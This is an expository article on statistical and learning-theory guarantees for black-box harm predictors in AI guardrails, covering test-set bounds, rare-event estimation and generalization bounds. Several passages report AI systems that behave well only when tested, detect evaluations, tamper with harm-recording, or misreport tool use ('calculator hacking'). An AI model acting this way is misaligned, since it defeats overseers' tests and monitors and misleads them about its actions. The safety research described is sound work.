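# Learning-theoretic guarantees for black-box predictions of harm

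## What a guarantee about a harm predictor says

Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies when a rule learned from examples will also hold for other cases. Its theorems typically put an upper limit on how often the learned rule will be wrong. They could be used to decide whether to trust a harm predictor, a model that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns either the probability that harm will follow or a yes or no. The action might be a command that a software agent is about to run, a payment, or a turn of a steering wheel.

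A harm predictor usually works inside a guardrail, a rule that blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a set threshold, such as 1%. Most guardrails now in use are cruder. According to *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026), they sort a model's outputs into safe and unsafe using labelled examples, which makes them brittle when a new kind of hazard appears. The paper instead trains a guardrail on the consequences of actions, such as collisions in simulated driving or overspending in simulated shopping. It also points out that blocking an action can be unsafe. For example, if a car is heading for an obstacle at speed, an agent that refuses to steer can cause the crash. So even with a perfect harm predictor, a guardrail is safe only when there is a safe alternative to the blocked action.

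### Why the predictor is opaque

The predictors are neural networks. A large neural network is a black-box model, which means people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand the computation in between well enough to check it. The network's owner can print out every number in it, but nobody wrote those numbers with a meaning in mind. Developers design a training process, and that process adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the data. The network's state as it runs is another long list of numbers that a human reader cannot interpret.

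Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for a full account of a network, which meant breaking it into components that a person can understand and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Neither announcement shows that a full account is impossible, but anyone who must decide soon whether to rely on a harm predictor should not count on having one. An easier way to inspect a model, reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may be becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better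 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic and offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network in whose last layer almost no neuron used to make sense. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. The hypothesis is very good news if it holds up, but checking a harm predictor would still require tracing how those neurons together produce the number it returns for a particular action.

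Another approach, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), trains one module to describe a network's internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. But training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful description, so the descriptions are leads for an investigator to corroborate and do not certify a prediction. Whether a good enough guarantee makes it unnecessary to look inside the network is a separate dispute.

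### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed plan for using a harm predictor under a guarantee. It proposes that AI systems in critical roles meet the kind of standard that regulators already apply to aircraft and nuclear plants, with the risk quantified. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, through a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computation grows.

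The qualification "relative to the world model" can weaken the guarantee considerably, as a calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 90% over 100,000 steps, but only about 37% over a million.

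They therefore grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, and people can test the generator by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have proposed. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. At Level 4, the models are formally verified abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. The scale measures safety rather than openness to inspection, though both increase from Level 1 to Level 3.

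An opaque harm predictor combines the world model and the specification in one learned function, and the world-model half of that function is at Level 1, near the bottom of the scale. This is awkward for the proposal because it makes the world model opaque, which is where Dalrymple and colleagues least want opacity. They are willing to let the AI system under test remain uninterpretable, so long as people can trust the world model that the verifier uses, ideally because they can understand it.

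Dalrymple and colleagues also grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and hold that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability never exceeds it. A bound from learning theory has nearly the same form, but there is a small chance, fixed in advance, that unrepresentative data make it too low. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise as one way to extend test results from a limited domain to a broader one. They expect it to fall short for the most capable systems, because any inference from tests assumes that the test cases resemble those met in use, and a system that can tell the two apart could behave well only in the test.

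*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out one part of the programme, the verifier, in more detail. It uses a weighted set of theories about the world to derive upper bounds on the probability of harm. Bengio also signed the original proposal, but the later paper says it is an open question whether and how the programme can be realised.

### A million actions a day

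To compare guarantees, suppose a guardrail screens 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful actions and 999,900 safe ones.

A model that always answers "safe" is 99.99% accurate on these cases but stops no harmful actions. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the predictor passes as safe, matters more. For this model it is 100%. A predictor with a 1% miss rate lets through one harmful action a day, or 365 a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the severity of the harm, which could range from a misdirected refund to a poisoned reservoir.

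Many theorems bound the overall error and leave the miss rate to the reader. The conversion is simple but costly. If the predictor errs on at most a share ε of all cases, and a share p of all cases is harmful, then in the worst case every error is a miss, so

miss rate ≤ ε / p.

If p is 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires an ε of at most one in a million. An overall error of 0.01% guarantees nothing about misses, although it would be excellent in most applications of machine learning.

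A bound on misses alone is not enough, because a guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Suppose a predictor screens a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and it catches 99 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It then blocks 9,999 safe actions a day. Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked actions are harmful, so a person reviewing them may start to approve them without checking carefully.

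### Four questions for any guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of the simplest kind of guarantee. A self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and the engineers conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same operating conditions. The value of such a guarantee depends on what quantity it bounds, what the probability is taken over, which assumptions it needs, and whether anyone can check those assumptions.

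For the car, the guarantee bounds the number of failures per mile, where a failure means that the test driver stepped in. A near miss that the driver didn't notice does not count. Harm predictors have a worse version of this problem, since a theorem can only bound errors against recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event and leave the process for producing data about it to future work. They also describe how an agent might tamper with such a process by steering towards unusual states of the world in which harm occurs but is not recorded.

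"Probably" refers to the luck of the test. A car that fails at random once per million miles on average still has a more than one-in-three chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so a clean test of that length is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In learning theory, the error level ε is the error rate that the guarantee allows in use, and the confidence parameter δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the data were unlucky. With an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, a data set of the given size has at least a 95% chance of yielding a predictor that errs on at most 1% of new cases. Neither number is the probability that the particular action being considered will do harm. The guarantee can hold even if the predictor is much worse than average on that kind of action.

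Relying on the car's record assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles. The usual formal version of this assumption is that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that every case, in testing and in use, comes independently from one fixed distribution. Nobody can fully check this in advance, because it is partly a claim about future cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could fail for the car if other drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them. For powerful AI, they advise assuming that the distribution will change, since using such systems itself creates unprecedented situations.

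### Probably approximately correct

The classic guarantee for a learned model is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") definition, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It uses a hypothesis class, which is the set of models or theories that the learning algorithm chooses from, such as all the functions a given network can compute with different parameters. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the true account of the world is in that class.

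A hypothesis class is PAC-learnable if some learning procedure, given enough i.i.d. examples, returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error on new cases is at most ε. This must hold for any choice of ε and δ, any distribution of cases, and whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

In symbols, let D be the distribution of cases, let f be the true labelling (1 for harmful, 0 for safe), and let err(h) be the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a new case x from D. The class H is PAC-learnable if there are a learning algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every D, every f in H and every n ≥ m(ε, δ),

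Pr[ err(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is a set of n labelled examples from D and the outer probability ranges over the draw of S. An "agnostic" version of the definition drops realizability. It then promises only an error within ε of the best model in H, which is little comfort if the best model in H is bad.

A toy case shows how a proof of this kind works. Harm depends on one number, say a dose, and every dose at or above some unknown limit is harmful. The learner sets its cut-off at the lowest harmful dose among its examples, or labels every dose safe if it has seen no harmful one. Its only errors are doses between the true limit and the cut-off. Some band of doses just above the limit contains a share ε of all cases. If at least one example falls in this band, the cut-off does too, and the error is at most ε. (If harmful doses make up less than ε of all cases, the error is below ε anyway.)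 The chance that all n examples miss the band is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), and this bound falls to δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, 300 examples are enough.

In the example of a million actions a day, a sample of 300 contains 0.03 harmful actions on average. In about 97% of such samples, the learner sees no harmful actions, so it labels every later action "safe" and is wrong on 0.01% of them. This is well within the guarantee of at most 1% error, even though the predictor misses every harmful action. Using the same guarantee to ensure that it misses at most 1% of harmful actions requires an ε of one in a million and about 3 million examples, roughly 300 of them harmful.

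An easier way to avoid misses in the toy case is to put the cut-off just above the highest safe dose in the data. The same argument gives the same ε and δ, but every error is now a false alarm, however few examples the learner has. This depends entirely on realizability. If some patients are allergic and a small dose harms them, then no single limit separates safe doses from harmful ones, the true rule lies outside the class, and the learner predicts that those small doses are safe. The data might expose the mistake, since a harmful dose below a safe one contradicts the assumption. But if allergic patients are rare, a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them, and the data will then fit the wrong class perfectly.

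## Testing the model on cases it has not seen

The toy learner's guarantee failed when the true rule lay outside its hypothesis class, but a test on fresh cases doesn't depend on any such class. The developers keep some labelled cases out of training, run the finished model on them and count its errors. The resulting bound on the error rate holds for a neural network, a lookup table or random guessing, because it requires no assumptions about how the model works. Generalization bounds, by contrast, use the model's own training data and so need some measure of the model's complexity.

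### The 3/n rule

Suppose the model's true failure rate is p and the n test cases are i.i.d. The chance that the model gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. After a clean test we can therefore reject every value of p that would have made such luck less likely than δ. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

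For a δ of 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so if n independent cases show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A test of 100 cases with no failures gives a bound of 3%, and one of 3,000 gives 0.1%.

If the model fails k times, the exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, applies the same reasoning. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

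Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 cases if none fail, 473 if one fails, or 628 if two fail.

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, because it is easy to write down:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Hoeffding's inequality is valid, but it requires more test cases than necessary when failures are rare. After 299 cases without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and it needs about 15,000 such cases to reach 1%. Its margin is wide enough to cover a model that fails half the time, whose results vary much more from one test to the next than those of a model that rarely fails.

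### Finding the harmful cases

In the running example, a guardrail screens a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes 299 independent harmful cases with none missed. To find that many in ordinary traffic, a team would have to label about 3 million actions, or three days' worth. Getting the same assurance by bounding the overall error at one in a million takes about as many, since it requires about 3 million cases with no errors. Labelling only the actions that the predictor flagged would be much quicker, but it would not reveal any misses, because every miss is among the actions the predictor passed.

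If one miss a day is too many, the test has to be larger. To show that the expected number of misses over some period is below one, a tester needs to run about three times as many harmful cases as will occur in that period, with no misses. For a year of this guardrail's use, that is about 109,000 harmful cases.

A payments company may have thousands of records of misdirected refunds, but nobody has 299 records of poisoned reservoirs. The few such disasters on record are hardly independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, since attackers and defenders learn from them. Developers therefore write or simulate harmful cases. The theorem still holds, but only for the distribution that the simulator draws from. The claim becomes "with 95% confidence, the predictor misses at most 1% of the harms that our simulator produces". Running another million simulations tightens the bound but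 doesn't show that real harms resemble simulated ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this gap can be in a related task, forecasting how often a chat model will misbehave after release. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This is about as realistic as a simulated test gets, and most predicted rates were within a small factor of the rates after release. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated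 environment and the real one. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it does not cover an error of this kind.

Handwritten tests also make it easier for a system to behave well only when tested, a danger Dalrymple and colleagues point out, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell evaluations from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every traditional test category as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

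### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

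Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by running the software as a black box. If the chance of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

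One proposed shortcut was to extrapolate from how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. A flight-control system handling ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

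Faster testing is more promising for a harm predictor than it was for flight control. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day in use, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing to meet the same 10-hour requirement. A neural network can score cases much faster than they arise, and on many machines at once. But Butler and Finelli note that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. This is the main limit on testing a harm predictor, because extra computers do not produce more cases of real harm.

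*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and a few million miles would be enough to test for them. Testing a harm predictor would probably likewise give good evidence about how it handles small, frequent harms and very little about how it handles disasters.

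A second predictor may not make up for the missing tests, because both predictors may miss the same cases. If each independently misses 1% of harmful cases, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and using several versions increased reliability by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely. To check the 1 in 10,000 figure directly, a tester would have to treat the pair as a single black box and run about 30,000 harmful cases without a joint miss.

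### Adding prior evidence

These calculations ignore everything known about a system except its test record. Littlewood and Strigini consider what happens when an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it by Bayes' rule. For an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that the next t hours will also be free of failures. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So even odds of surviving another 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ hours of clean testing. Stronger prior beliefs reduce the testing, but in one of their examples an observer who wants even odds of 10⁶ hours after testing for only 1,000 has to believe in the 10⁶ hours more or less from the start.

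*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, nonetheless argues for using prior evidence. It objects that Kalra and Paddock's framing considers only a car's accident-free miles. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the vehicle reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

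Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to do this without inventing a full probability distribution. The assessor states one modest belief, such as a 90% probability that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Let θ be the prior probability that the failure rate is at most p₀, and let p₁ be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, all the favourable probability sits exactly at p₀ and all the rest sits just above p₁. After n clean cases, the probability that the failure rate is at most p₁ is therefore at least

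θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₁)ⁿ ].

With a θ of 90%, a p₀ of 0.1% and a p₁ of 1%, this reaches 95% after 83 clean harmful cases, compared with 299 under the classical rule. With a θ of 50% it takes 326. (The conclusion is also of a different kind. It is a probability that the miss rate is low, whereas classical confidence describes how often the test procedure misleads.)

The saving depends on having good grounds for the 90%. Engineers can often point to a well-understood design, but they can't do that with an opaque network. They might appeal to a track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But confirming that eight earlier predictors each had a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000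 harmful cases for each, or 24,000 in all, to save 216 cases on the ninth. This makes sense only if years of use have already supplied those cases, and if the new network is similar enough to the old ones for their record to count. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. Strong claims remain hard to prove, as is conceded in the mailing-list message itself.

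### Using the test set more than once

All these bounds assume that the developers chose the model without looking at the test cases. Suppose they instead train 20 predictors, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and run all of them on the same 299 harmful cases. Each predictor has about a 5% chance of missing none. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses none, and the developers will want to deploy that one.

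When the list of candidates is fixed in advance, dividing δ by the number of candidates keeps the total chance of a misleading result below δ. For 20 candidates, this only about doubles the number of harmful cases required, from 299 to 597.

Testing is harder when developers look at the results, change the model and test again. If they see which cases the model missed and train on those, the next version can pass by memorising them, which makes its clean result worthless. An outside tester can prevent this by keeping the cases secret and reporting only "fail" until a version passes. The developers then learn only that every earlier version failed, so their next version is the one they would have built after the same number of failures on any other test set. Dividing δ by the number of attempts allowed is again enough. But developers usually want to know more than whether a model failed.

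*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to tell developers more about how their models perform on the test set. A program holds the test set and answers developers' questions, such as "what is this model's error?" If the answer on the test set roughly matches the answer on the training set, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. Otherwise it returns the test answer with random noise added. The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any one case. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that large mismatches are infrequent. In a demonstration on data with random labels, where no model can do better than 50%, ordinary reuse of a test set produced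 an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the program gave the correct 50%.

For harm predictors, the repair requires many harmful cases because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the desired precision, as it does with Hoeffding's inequality. At miss rates around 1%, the requirement therefore starts at roughly 15,000 harmful cases rather than 299. Using a new test set for each final candidate may require fewer cases.

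### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If failures occur less often than once in n cases, a sample of n will usually contain none. Researchers have tried to learn more from a sample of the same size by making failures more common in it and correcting for this afterwards, or by extrapolating from cases that came close to failing.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test sample. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use. The tester draws cases from another distribution, Q, that makes failures more likely, and gives each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x). A failure that is 1,000 times more likely under Q than under P therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The sum of the weights divided by the number of cases drawn is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. This holds as long as Q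 gives some probability to every failure that P does.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked a particular target token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next token, which had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ over random inputs. They found the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs, and then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely.

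Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a failure. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method treats the two parts as independent, though they are only known to be uncorrelated. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that need no search, because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily work out the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

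Parulekar and Liu (2026) return to the same setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and show that the two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. Importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and returns zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their own method, which moves in stages through the space of activations towards failure, is often more accurate when errors in both directions count equally. When underestimates matter much more, as they would in an audit for catastrophic risk, the recombination method can be the better choice.

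Later work applies these ideas to larger models and longer outputs, where the rare event comes from randomness in the model's replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random replies. The researchers altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweighted the results. This let them estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the model's weights instead, and tested the method on events as rare as 10⁻⁹ in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the events below 10⁻⁷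 that were easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

A factor of 16 would be good enough for many decisions. Under-coverage, as Yang and colleagues call it, is the more serious danger. Suppose a model can fail by a common route with probability 10⁻⁶ and by an obscure one with probability 10⁻⁹, and the altered model almost always takes the obscure route. Then nearly every run of the estimator gives about 10⁻⁹, and the close agreement between runs looks reassuring. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a very rare run would give an enormous value.

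Unbiasedness alone therefore gives a lower limit on the true rate of failure, when the tester needs an upper limit. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative and is right on average has at most a 5% chance of being at least 20 times the true rate. So an estimate of 10⁻⁶ shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. It gives no upper limit unless the tester can also argue that the sampler hasn't neglected a likely route to failure. The same limitation applies to the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which samples from the original model instead of an altered one. It copies the partly written replies that seem to be heading for the rare event and divides the probability weight among the copies. The estimate is unbiased whatever rule the method uses to choose which replies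 to copy, but a poor rule can still leave the dangerous replies unsampled in almost every run.

All of these methods also need to recognise failures automatically, millions of times. A program can easily check which token a model produced, but deciding whether a harm predictor missed a harm requires knowing whether harm would have followed. In practice, another model or a simulator would have to judge that, and its mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

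Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the other approach, extrapolating from near-failures, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, which can be informative even when no sampled response is bad. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, and fits the curve to the ten highest values. For example, if one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when n grows tenfold. If it falls by a third again for each further factor of ten, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

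When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so they could have directly tested every deployment they simulated. Extending the forecasts to billions of queries assumes that the linear trend behind them continues beyond the tested range.

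The forecasting method also assumes that the test queries include the kinds that will turn out to be the worst. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, and a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. A better forecasting formula may not help, since a model's scores on common inputs may carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

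Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and penalise the model when the small part gives a poor forecast of the worst scores in the large one. In their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a grid of hidden traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. A developer could train a harm predictor this way, but the forecast could still miss kinds of harm that are absent from the whole set of inputs.

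## Bounds from the simplicity of the trained model

A generalization bound uses the training cases as evidence, so developers don't have to set any aside for testing. But training selects a model because it fits those cases, so the good fit could be luck, just as the best of 20 predictors can pass a test by luck. Training a large network amounts to choosing from vastly more than 20 candidates.

### Counting the candidates

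Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and the trained model makes no errors on n i.i.d. examples. Any one model in H whose true error rate is above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such models, so the probability that any of them fits the data is at most |H|e^(−εn). This falls to δ once

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With that many examples, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every model in H that fits the data has an error of at most ε. This guarantee holds however the training algorithm searched H. Developers also don't need to assume realizability, because they can check whether their model fits the data.

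If H contains only one model, ln|H| is zero. For an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the formula then gives 300 examples, the same as a held-out test without failures. With 20 models it gives about 600, as it did for the 20 predictors. The ln|H| term accounts for the extra examples needed when the model is chosen after seeing the data.

A network with one billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11 billion, and an ε of 1% requires about 1.1 trillion examples. To bound the miss rate this way, all 1.1 trillion would have to be harmful cases. The guardrail in the running example receives 100 of those a day, so collecting enough would take 30 million years.

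Most trained models make some errors on their training data. Hoeffding's inequality and the same counting argument then give

err(h) ≤ train(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where err(h) is again the true error rate and train(h) is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

Counting models doesn't work for an infinite class, such as all possible cut-offs for a harmful dose. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of cases. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for dose cut-offs, because a cut-off can label any single dose safe or harmful, but no cut-off can label the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one safe. It is 3 for straight lines dividing a plane. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, a learner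 that fits its data perfectly needs at most on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, so d roughly replaces ln|H| in the earlier bound.

A VC bound is useless if the class can fit every possible labeling of the training set, since a perfect fit is then no evidence that the model will do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that this is true of ordinary neural networks. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten categories, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its error on new images was about 90%, no better than chance. The same network trained on the correct labels also fitted them perfectly, but it got 86 to 89% of new images right.

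Any bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and the training error has the same value for both networks. It must be at least about 90% to hold for the network that memorised random labels, so it is at least that high for the good network too. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

Theorists then tried measures that depend on the trained weights, such as their overall size. The resulting bounds can be even looser. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a bound of this type for a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network's test error was 0.5 per cent, and the bound was about 300 million per cent.

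Most of the older bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that such bounds can be uninformative even when the set is limited to the models that training really produces. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of nearly equal size in 1,000 dimensions, and it classified new points well. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The altered data looked just like a fresh sample, yet the network got nearly all of it wrong. A uniform bound must hold even when a network is paired with a typical-looking sample on which it fails, so in this example the bound stays close to 100% however well the network performs.

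### Giving short descriptions more weight

The finite-class bound divides δ equally among all the models, but nothing requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, the analyst can give each model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow a failure probability of δP(h) for that model. The bound becomes

err(h) ≤ train(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Compression is a convenient way to choose the weights. The analyst fixes a file format in advance, in which no model's code is the beginning of another's. If L(h) is the length of h's code in bits, the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, and the result is the compression bound:

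err(h) ≤ train(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The penalty now depends on the size of the compressed file rather than the number of parameters. With a million training examples and a δ of 5%, the penalty is about 6 percentage points for a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, and about 7,400 percentage points for the billion-parameter network stored in full. The bound is valid even if simple models are no more likely to be true, but it is loose if the weights assigned to the models favour the wrong ones.

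PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a model that picks its parameters at random each time it makes a prediction. Let P be the prior distribution over models and Q, the posterior, the distribution that training produces. Q does not have to come from Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average err(h) ≤ average train(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It measures how far the data moved the learner from its starting point, and it is zero if the data changed nothing. If Q puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is almost the same as the compression bound.

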